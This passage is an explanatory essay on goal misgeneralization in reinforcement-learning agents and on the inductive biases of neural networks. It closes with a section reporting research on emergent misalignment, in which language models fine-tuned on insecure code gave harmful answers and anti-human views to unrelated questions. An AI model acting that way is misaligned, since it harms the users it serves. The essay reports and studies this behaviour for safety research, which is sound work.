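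The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally went to the end of the level, sometimes running into the coin on the way and often missing it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a control in which the coin was invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible, which suggests that it had hit the moved coins only by accident.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents on games that placed the coin randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of levels. The larger that share, the less often the agents went past the coin to the end. A commenter on their forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), read their chart of the results as showing that 2 per cent was enough to cut these failures to about a third. He also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose.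 He guessed that a few unusual levels were enough to teach an agent that running right was not always the answer, but not enough to make it good at anything harder.

Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level. Their agent then collected coins anywhere in the level, even far from where coins had appeared in training. A little variety was therefore enough to settle which goal the agent learned in this game. But developers can add such variety only if they know which feature to vary, and Shah and colleagues point out that countless features stay fixed throughout any training run.

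A further experiment showed that "go to the end of the level" is only a loose description of the CoinRun agent's goal. The agent has two parts, a policy that picks the actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level, and highest when the agent was just in front of the end wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference. Then they made the wall permeable. A policy in line with the critic would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it, but all 114 times that the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. Reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right all earned the same reward in training. The critic's estimates ended up most closely matching the goal of reaching the wall, and the policy most closely matched the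 goal of moving right, although both had learned from the same levels.

Looking inside the network during ordinary play could have given the wrong impression of the agent's goal. An earlier study found that the critic of an agent trained on standard CoinRun gave positive weight to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the critic generally no longer did this. Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the earlier study, commented that the comparison mixed two slightly different versions of the game, which might explain part of the change. He still had no doubt that "get to the end of the level" was the best description of what the agent did.

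Koch and colleagues found similar results in other games. In one, an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. In another, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

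### Did the agent make a mistake?

In every level the CoinRun agent trained on, the coin was at the end of the level, so nothing in its experience favoured the coin. A person who had learned the game from the score alone might also have taken the end of the level to be the goal. Koch and colleagues grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin. They answer that this is the difficulty, because realistic environments are also likely to contain proxies that match the reward throughout training and later stop matching it.

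That answer involves conceding that the agent made no error of inference. I think the concession is right, and it weakens the argument only slightly, because "misgeneralization" means a mismatch between the agent's behaviour and what the developers intended. The developers wanted an agent that pursued the coin and got something else, regardless of who is to blame.

The argument then depends on how rarely training separated the true goal from the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides levels into those that distinguish the two goals and those that do not. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share afterwards. The risk is greatest when α is close to zero, and the harm is greatest when β is close to one. In the CoinRun experiment, α ran from zero to about 10 per cent, while β was close to 100 per cent. The objection holds in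 full only when α is exactly zero. If 1 per cent of training levels have a moved coin, an agent that always runs to the end has seen evidence against doing so. But it loses at most 1 per cent of its average reward by ignoring that evidence, so it stays within the near-optimal set for any ε above that.

Shah and colleagues built a small game to show this. An agent earns reward by collecting apples and loses reward when the monsters chasing it catch it. Picking up a shield earns nothing, but a shielded agent destroys the next monster that hits it. They trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In games of 200 steps, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Another agent, trained on games of 100 steps, had met situations without monsters and behaved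 almost exactly like one trained on the full 200. Yet the 25-step games had contained the information needed to distinguish the goal of collecting apples from that of collecting shields, since the first agent had earned reward for apples and never for a shield. Its failure was also partial, because it collected fewer shields than it would have if shields had been its only aim.

In other cases the evidence arrived after training. One agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order. When paired with a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order, it still followed the partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It received its past reward as an input, so it had evidence at every step that it was failing. But it had never trained with a misleading partner, so it had never had a reason to use that evidence. Nobody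 designed this failure. Researchers found it in an agent that others had built for a different purpose.

An agent that keeps learning can correct itself, though perhaps too late. Shah and colleagues let an agent learn continuously in a world where it earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it was good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent could not recover.

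Explicit instructions do not always determine a model's goal either. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the model asks for the values of unknown letters in a sum and then gives the answer. Every example had two unknowns. When a new sum had one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right number of questions. When it had none, Gopher tended to ask a needless question, such as what the value of 6 was, although the prompt told it to answer once all the values were known.

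These examples show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of them to produce it. The examples also don't show whether another run of the same training would have ended with the same goal. The repeated runs of image classifiers raised the same question about predictions.

### A yellow line and a yellow gem

In another maze experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem, neither in a fixed position. The agent had to generalize by colour or by shape, and it went to the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Other seeds gave the same result.

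Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find out why. They noticed a flaw in the original set-up. The game shrinks each picture from 512 pixels square to 64 before the agent receives it. This erased the line from about half the mazes but the gem from only a fifth, so the agent often had no red line to choose. The yellow gem was also a slightly different shade from the yellow line used in training.

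They built simpler mazes, each five squares by five, with clearly visible objects in pure colours and no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about forty minutes of computing instead of forty hours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set both the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. Then they tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes.

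They measured each agent's competence by the average number of steps it took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. They measured its preference by how often it reached one object before the other. Even an agent heading straight for one object will sometimes step on the other by accident. To find out how often, they ran an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time. They therefore treated reaching an object first 80 per cent of the time as a full preference for it.

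When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and remained competent, as in the original experiment. Several were just as competent but had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, others still preferred the gem, and most remained competent. When the line was blue, some agents were no longer competent.

It is strange for an agent to prefer shape only when the line is green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's explanation starts with how the agent receives a picture, as three grids of numbers that give the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. Yellow is red and green together, with no blue. On a black background, the objects appear in the three grids as follows.

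| Object | Red grid | Green grid | Blue grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |

An agent could find the yellow line in training by using the red grid, the green grid or both, and earn the same reward each way. An agent that uses only the green grid cannot see a red line, so it goes to the gem. A green line looks exactly like the training line to it, so it may well go to the line. An agent that uses only the red grid should do the reverse. An observer might think the green-grid agent cares about colour in one test and shape in the other, but it behaves as it does in both because it uses only the green grid.

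The patterned backgrounds of the original game complicate this, because their colours are spread unevenly over the three grids, which makes objects easier to find in some grids than in others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that this was why red and green lines had given such different results. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for the two colours became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, which is consistent with their using both grids.

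This gave them a way to test the explanation. If the choice of grid decides the outcome, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. Across the 100 agents, a linear fit between the two preferences had an R² of 0.56, so one preference accounted for a little over half of the variation in the other, less than they had expected. One agent did not fit this pattern. It preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. They suggest it may have learned the shape of the line, with a weaker preference for green.

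Another result doesn't fit this explanation well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid shows the line. A yellow line looks identical to a red one in that grid, so the agents should have gone to a yellow line rather than a red gem, but about half went to each. The researchers do not know why.

They also looked for rare outcomes by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and testing each on eleven pairs of objects. Only Agent-439 (the number is its seed) strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Its preference was not a fluke of measurement, because a test on 1,000 mazes has a standard error of under two percentage points. But they found it by searching through thousands of measurements, which will usually turn up something odd. The true rate of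 such agents is much less certain, since one case in 512 is compatible with anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in 90.

The green-line test is the best evidence here that chance can determine how an agent's goal extends beyond its training data. The agents had the same reward, the same training method and mazes from the same generator, and they were equally good at reaching the yellow line. When tested with a green line and a yellow gem, they competently went to different places, and nobody could have predicted from the training score where each would go.

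Still, this evidence comes from one toy maze in a workshop paper. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that the maze may have been too simple for agents to learn anything general about colour or shape, and that real images rarely contain such pure colours. In the original test with the red line, most seeds agreed with each other, so a researcher who had run only that test might have concluded that the agents generalize by colour. In the mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), shape usually influenced an agent's choices more than colour did.

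## What decides which extension a network picks?

Some of the choices that Ramanauskas and Şimşek observed in their mazes were due to chance. In other experiments, copies of a network all learned the same rule, even though the data did not require it. Teney and colleagues' ordinary networks all relied on the handwritten digit in each collage, and the CoinRun agents kept running to the end of the level. Researchers trace these preferences, which nobody programmed, to how gradient descent searches for a fit and how networks encode functions, but their proofs mostly cover networks far simpler than those in use.

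### The smallest weights that fit

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the greenhouse robot rates each plant by

w₁ × wilting + w₂ × nearness to the heater

and waters the plants with high ratings. In training, every wilting plant has a wilting signal of 1 and a heater signal of 3, and its rating should be 10. Healthy plants have zero for both. Any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 10 fit. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to its feature's signal, so if both weights start at zero, w₂ stays three times as large as w₁ and the descent ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3. In the new building, a wilting plant far from the heater gets a rating of 1, and a healthy plant beside the heater gets 9.

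These weights have the smallest sum of squares of any that fit, as in D'Amour and colleagues' simplified network. The same is true of every linear model that gradient descent fits starting from zero weights. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the weights, so the final weights are also a weighted sum of the training inputs. Any other perfect fit equals the final weights plus a list of numbers d that gives zero on every training input. So d is perpendicular to the final weights, and the other fit's sum of squares is larger by the sum of squares of d.

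Which weights are smallest depends on the units. If the programmer had recorded the heater signal as 0.3 instead of 3, the descent would have ended near w₁ = 9.2 and w₂ = 2.8. The wilting plant would get about 9 and the healthy one less than 1, so the robot would do what the developers wanted. The epidemic forecast similarly depended on whether the program adjusted D or 1/D.

Soudry and colleagues proved a related result for linear classifiers in 2018, cited in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). When a straight boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent converges to the boundary with the largest margin, the one farthest from the nearest training examples. Such a boundary would normally use every helpful feature, because each one adds distance, but networks with hidden layers often rely on only a few.

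### Features learned first

One factor is that a network learns little from examples it already gets right by a wide margin. A common loss for a yes-or-no label is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m measures how strongly the network favours the correct answer. Each example pushes on the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when m is 0 and about 0.007 when m is 5. If an easy feature has already raised m from 0 to 5, the example pushes the network towards any other feature about 75 times more weakly than before.

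*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation" and proved, in a simplified model, that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with a network of 500 hidden units trained on two classes of points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and the network uses both coordinates. When the points are moved slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone separates the classes, the network ignores the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard remedies for overfitting did not make the network use the vertical coordinate.

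Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how far this preference goes. (This is not the Shah who led the work on goal misgeneralization.) They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes using that feature alone. A feature that is low for one class and high for the other needs one piece, while a feature that puts one class in the middle and the other on both sides needs two.

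They then proved a theorem about a network with one hidden layer whose input is d numbers. The first number predicts the label perfectly with one threshold, the second predicts it perfectly with two, and the rest are noise. After a number of training steps that does not grow with d, the network makes almost no errors on new data. Its weights on the first number are then roughly √d times as large as those on the second, which have barely changed. A large-margin network would weight the two equally. The proof uses a loss that falls to exactly zero once the network classifies an example by a wide enough margin, after which that example no longer affects the weights on the second number.

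Their best-known experiment uses images that each show a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class a zero always sits above a car, and in the other a one always sits above a truck. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, and all four classified new ones perfectly. Replacing each vehicle with a randomly chosen one left the networks' scores essentially unchanged, but doing the same to the digits reduced the scores to chance level.

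The vehicles were a useful cue, since one of the four designs reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on them alone. But a network that learned the vehicles would have made some errors that the digits avoid. The digits were therefore the better cue as well as the easier one, which weakens the example a little. The synthetic data do not have this flaw, because networks trained only on the complex features reached 100 per cent accuracy. When one simple feature was also present, networks ignored the complex ones, even when there were 249 of them.

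Networks can prefer a simple feature even when a complex one predicts the label better. In another test, the simple feature predicted the label 95 per cent of the time, and each complex feature always predicted it. Six networks of different sizes all relied on the simple feature and scored about 94 or 95 per cent on held-out data, even though a search over training settings had chosen the best version of each. They scored 98 per cent or more on their training data, so they must have fitted many of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new data. This is not underspecification, because a network that used a complex feature would have scored higher on the held-out data. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs helped.

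Later work has extended the theory. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave a general definition of simplicity bias and proved it for one-hidden-layer networks. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) covers data that no straight boundary can separate, and reports that a network again relied mainly on the digits in a ten-class version of the digit and photograph test. The evidence for large modern networks is still observational. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), deep transformers typically learn interactions between few inputs before interactions between many, but the bias as a whole is "still not fully explained".

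### How much of the parameter space a function fills

A second account, which does not depend on gradient descent, is that far more settings of a network's weights produce some functions than others. In a network whose weights can each be only +1 or −1, a function that requires particular values for ten weights and leaves the rest free is produced by one setting in 1,024. A function that requires particular values for twenty weights is produced by about one in a million. If both functions fit the training data, choosing at random among the settings that fit would produce the first about a thousand times as often as the second.

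Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis proposed a general form of this idea in 2019. If K(f) stands for the complexity of a function f, meaning the length of the shortest program that computes it, then the probability that random weights produce f is at most about

2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b do not depend on f. Nobody can compute K exactly, so experiments use substitutes. The formula is also only an upper limit. It implies that complex functions are rare, but a particular simple function may be rare too.

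Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, studied how networks choose between equally good features. Each picture showed a single object on a black background. In training, the object's colour, shape, size and orientation all changed together with the label, so a network could use any of them and score 100 per cent. The test pictures combined these features in new ways. For example, if class 1 had been small squares of one colour at one orientation, a network's answer to a large square of a second colour at a third orientation revealed which cue it used.

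All three network designs the researchers tried, including a convolutional network and a vision transformer, preferred colour by a wide margin. The ranking barely changed over ten random initializations. Two of the designs relied on colour so completely that they did no better than chance when scored by any other cue. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied on size. On photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, the networks preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age, though these preferences were weaker than the one for colour.

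To estimate the complexity of each cue, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest convolutional network that could learn it almost perfectly on the training set:

| Cue | Parameters needed | Networks' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1st |
| Size | 4,600 | 2nd |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3rd |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4th |

The match is exact, though it is based on four cues. They also took networks that relied on each cue, disturbed their weights by varying amounts and trained them again on the ambiguous data. Networks that relied on colour kept doing so after large disturbances, while the others drifted towards colour. In this test, however, shape ranked above size. Because the networks went through ordinary training after each disturbance, the test cannot show whether they favour colour because colour solutions fill more of the parameter space or because gradient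 descent tends to move towards them.

### The optimizer or the parameter space?

Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by replacing the optimizer with Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. If these networks do as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent, the parameter space mostly determines which extension a network picks. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that they do, and called this explanation the volume hypothesis.

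Guessing could work for a simple reason. Suppose random weights produce the true function with probability p. Then guessing takes about 1/p tries on average, so it considers about 1/p functions. A function that is wrong on a fraction e of cases fits n random examples with probability (1 − e)^n. If p is one in a million and e is 5 per cent, 370 examples make it very unlikely that any function with that error rate or higher fits them all. A simple true function has a large p and so needs few examples. Buzaglo and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a theorem in 2024 for data without label errors, as *Deep lifts* (2026) recounts. Other proofs allow label errors, but only for networks in which each weight takes one of two values.

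Experiments have given conflicting results on whether guessed networks do as well as trained ones. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) attributes Chiang and colleagues' result to the setup of their comparison. In Peleg and Hein's own tests, guessed networks did worse than trained ones, and widening the network improved only the trained ones. They could use at most 32 training examples with two classes, because guessing quickly becomes too slow. A random function fits 32 yes-or-no labels about once in four billion tries. Yang and colleagues (2026) instead used a method from molecular physics to estimate how many networks have each level of accuracy, with much more data. In many of their models, the typical network that fit the training data did at least as well as a carefully trained one.

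Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied small image networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1, trained on 30, 300 and 600 pictures. They explored the possible weight settings with a random walk that adds a growing penalty for returning to accuracy levels it has already visited often. The penalty needed at each level shows how many networks have that accuracy. Gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, which fits both sets of earlier results. But 600 pictures is a very small training set, and real networks do not have two-valued weights.

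Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, answered this question for one kind of model, matrix factorization. The model has to recover a table of numbers from a few measurements, and it represents the table as a product of several other tables, which act as its layers. The measurements don't determine much of the table, but the true table has a simple structure. Alexander and colleagues proved that widening the layers makes guessing worse, until it does no better than ignoring the measurements. Earlier proofs had shown that gradient descent recovers the table well, so the optimizer is necessary in this case. They also proved that adding layers makes guessing better, until it is perfect.

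The first result likely occurs because each entry of a very wide product is a sum of many independent random terms, so the entries behave like separate random draws and measuring some gives no information about the others. Multiplying many random tables together has the opposite effect, because the rows become nearly multiples of one another, which is about the simplest structure a table can have.

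*Neural Redshift* (2024) traces the cause to the network's design. In its experiment, Chiang and colleagues' result held under a different loss function but disappeared with an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions. So the parameter space of common networks does favour simple functions, but only because of how people designed those networks. The evidence supports neither side outright, since gradient descent is provably necessary in some models and provably unnecessary in others.

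The dispute matters less for how a goal extends, because both sides compare accuracy on new data from the training distribution. If "water what wilts" and "water what stands near the heater" both fit the training data perfectly, Guess and Check would return whichever takes up more of the parameter space, and the argument for it gives no reason to expect that to be the goal the developers wanted. Scimeca and colleagues point out that a preference for simple functions helps a network on familiar data but can hurt it after a shift if the simplest cue stops working.

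In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression to explain when more data should change which extension a network picks. The learner picks the rule that takes the fewest total bits to describe, counting both the rule and the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits and errs on 5 per cent of examples, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and never errs. Recording which examples the simple rule gets wrong takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the complex rule has the shorter total description after about 3,100 examples. Marty and colleagues found that real networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

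On this account, more data doesn't change which rule a network picks if both rules fit the data perfectly, because the complex rule is no more accurate and so nothing offsets its added complexity. The account may also explain why the networks of Shah, Tamuly and colleagues kept the simple feature that was right 95 per cent of the time, if their training set was too small for the complex feature's greater accuracy to outweigh its complexity. Nobody has tested that. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) raises the related question of how much the value of the bias varies between image tasks.

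### Goals in mazes

Almost all of this work concerns classifiers. A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, applied the parameter-space argument to goals. Its guess, made without experiments, was that "go to the end of the level" needs fewer weights than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", so more settings of the CoinRun network would encode it. A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things probably matters more, which is the same disagreement as in the work on classifiers.

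Brown and Young tested goals directly by training agents in mazes of eight by eight squares, each containing an object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). An agent had 200 steps to reach the object, earning 1 point if it did and losing 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then trained copies of each agent further on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 more. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that also held a second, worthless object, for a total of 298 agents.

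Afterwards they put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They added green objects and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran 100 mazes for each pair.

Since training had never asked the agents to choose between most of these objects, they might have chosen haphazardly. To check, Brown and Young borrowed the Elo system that ranks chess players. It gives each object a score V, and the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

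1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

An agent chooses A about 64 per cent of the time when A leads by 100 points. If an agent liked crosses better than rings, rings better than diamonds and diamonds better than crosses, no set of scores would fit. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest, getting the direction right for 89.7 per cent of those in which the agent had a clear preference.

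Agents can show this kind of consistency without weighing options, because an agent that heads for whatever most strongly triggers its learned detectors would rank objects consistently. But the result means that a developer could use 24 numbers to describe how each agent extends its goal.

In those results, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and the cross had the most influence of all. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses more than for red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond went for red things more than for diamonds. Black, the colour of the walls, had the least influence, and agents trained on black goals generalized by shape.

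Earlier training also affected what an agent valued. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the new feature less. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained on a red cross alone, because it already valued red, and red was enough to earn the reward. This is gradient starvation across two stages of training. Reversing the order of the goals could change the final preferences considerably if they shared a feature, but made little difference if they didn't.

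### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from the list of goals it had trained on, without looking at the agent. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

1. Describe each object by the ten possible features, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and a 0 for everything else.
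2. Give the simulated agent a list w of ten numbers. The value v of an object is the sum of φ·Sw, where φ is the object's description and S is a table, the saliency matrix, that sets how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far learning about one feature spills over into another.
3. Convert values into choices. Faced with objects a and b, the simulated agent picks a with probability e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
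4. Simulate the first stage of training by changing w, in small steps, so as to raise the probability of reaching the goal. A further term, weighted by a number τ, rewards keeping some randomness, and stops the process when the goal's value reaches 1/τ.
5. Simulate the next stage in the same way, starting from the w that the first stage left behind.
6. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, adjust S, τ and the starting value of w, and repeat.

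All 298 agents share the same 57 adjustable numbers. In mazes with only a goal, each simulated stage ends with the smallest change to w that raises the goal's value to the target. This is the same as the smallest-weights result, except that the search starts from what the agent has already learned instead of from zero.

Some arithmetic shows why this reproduces the effects of order. The fitted S gives these learning rates for the features used as goals: cross 8.9, ring 6.1, plus 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, diamond 3.5, black 1.6. The fitted τ makes the target value about 1.43. Ignoring spillover and starting from zero, each stage divides the missing value between the goal's two features in proportion to their rates:

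| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

In the third row, red already supplies 0.81 of the 1.43 when the second stage starts, so the cross gains less than half the value it would have gained alone. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Swapping the stages leaves the agent with a strong preference for crosses and a weaker one for diamonds.

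Brown and Young measured prediction error with the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted frequencies match the observed ones. They also ran weaker versions of the method for comparison.

| Version | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage, tested on two-stage | Fitted without worthless objects, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
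| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

A model that assigns a value to each feature and adds them up has an error of 0.125 even when it is fitted separately to each agent's own choices. The full method therefore gets about 89 per cent of the way from ignorance to the best that such a model could do. It also worked on kinds of training it had not been fitted to, since the error hardly rose when Brown and Young held out a quarter of the pipelines at a time. The method picked the preferred object in 88 per cent of clear cases, or 79 per cent when they left out the mazes in which the agent reached neither object.

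The table is relevant to the dispute about the optimizer. The version that uses only the last stage does much worse, so agents that had all learned the same final goal differed according to what they had learned before it. Drawing at random from the weights that fit the training data cannot reproduce that difference, because the draw doesn't depend on earlier training. The order of the stages matters less. The version that ignores it does nearly as well overall, and clearly worse only when predicting two-stage training from one-stage training.

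Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so they could not measure chance directly. They argue that the many similar pipelines partly make up for this, and the errors above give some support for that. A method that only receives the training history cannot predict differences due to the seed, so the seed's effect on how agents value features cannot account for more than the gap between 0.151 and 0.125. In these mazes, training history seems to matter much more than chance. The individual cases, such as the agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross, are less certain because each comes from one run. By contrast, the differences between Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents came only from the seed.

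### Shape or colour?

Scimeca and colleagues found that networks overwhelmingly prefer colour, while Brown and Young's agents usually preferred shape. Brown and Young attribute their result to the design of convolutional networks, and cite earlier studies in which such networks sorted objects by shape. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the three designs Scimeca and colleagues tested was also convolutional, and it preferred colour.

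Differences between the two studies' images probably explain more. Scimeca and colleagues' objects appeared in six sizes, forty orientations and about a thousand positions, so a network that used shape had to recognize an ellipse however it was turned or scaled, while colour looked the same every time. In Brown and Young's mazes, every cross had the same size and orientation, so a network could find it from a single small pattern of pixels. Colour was also less useful in the mazes, because black objects matched the walls. Using shape took a large network in Scimeca and colleagues' study and may have taken only a small one in Brown and Young's, although Brown and Young did not measure this.

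The tasks also differ. A classifier with three labels has to tell three colours apart to use colour at all, while an agent trained on one object in an otherwise plain maze can find it by anything that makes it stand out. The words "shape" and "colour" can also be misleading, as they were for Ramanauskas and Şimşek's single-grid agents. In general, according to *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a network settles on the hypothesis that fits the training data and best matches the learning algorithm's inductive biases. Changing the architecture or the pretraining can change which hypothesis that is.

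A developer therefore cannot look up whether networks prefer shape or colour. Brown and Young's learning rates came from 298 agents in one family of mazes with one network design, so anyone predicting a different agent's goals would have to estimate them again. Training the same agents on crosses that vary in size and angle would be an easy way to test the explanation from the pictures. If it is right, colour should gain influence relative to shape.

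## Does the same thing happen in language models?

Brown and Young could use the goals their maze agents had trained on earlier to predict much of what the agents valued. Language models have a much longer training history. Developers pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, train it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and often fine-tune it again for a particular job. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so earlier training is part of the inductive bias of every later stage.

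Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of requests for code, each answered with code that has an undisclosed security hole. The model could fit these examples by learning a narrow rule, to write insecure code when someone asks for code, or a broad one, to be the kind of assistant that harms the people it works for. Fine-tuning only makes the training answers more probable, and the two rules can make them equally probable. But if a user writes "I am bored", a model that learned the narrow rule might suggest a film, while one that learned the broad rule might suggest something dangerous.

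### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on insecure code often behave as the broad rule predicts. The models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code and became more likely to promote anti-human views. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes the controls. Fine-tuning on very similar examples without the misaligned behaviour did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code cannot be the cause by itself. Insecure code in an educational context produced less of the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the answers imply about whoever is writing them.

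In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a coding model with 32 billion parameters and found that the effect is uneven. They asked the model eight questions in three formats and had another language model score each answer from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). The table gives average scores for six of the questions. JSON is a structured format that programs use to exchange data.

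| Question about | Pretrained only | Before insecure code | After insecure code | After, answering in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wish | 89.8 | 100.0 | 77.8 | 92.3 |
| Making money quickly | 86.6 | 97.1 | 79.8 | 96.6 |
| Boredom | 97.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Trouble with a husband | 67.9 | 99.1 | 93.7 | 98.0 |
| Gender roles | 77.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Dinner party guests | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 98.3 |

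The scores varied widely around the averages. On the question about a wish, they had a standard deviation of 32 points, so the model must have given many harmless answers along with some very harmful ones. The table also shows that the pretrained model did much worse than the fine-tuned one on the questions about a husband and gender roles, and better on the first three. This counts against the simple explanation that fine-tuning wipes out the safety training and returns the model to its pretrained state.

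Training data can have broad effects without being harmful. Betley and colleagues described further cases in a later paper on what they called weird generalization. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for recorder solos played out of tune. These models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but models trained to express popular tastes did not. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even those with the most upvotes caused some. The misalignment from upvoted answers suggests that part of the damage comes from further training of any kind, which can weaken what the model learned in safety training.

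### Can ordinary training find the narrow rule?

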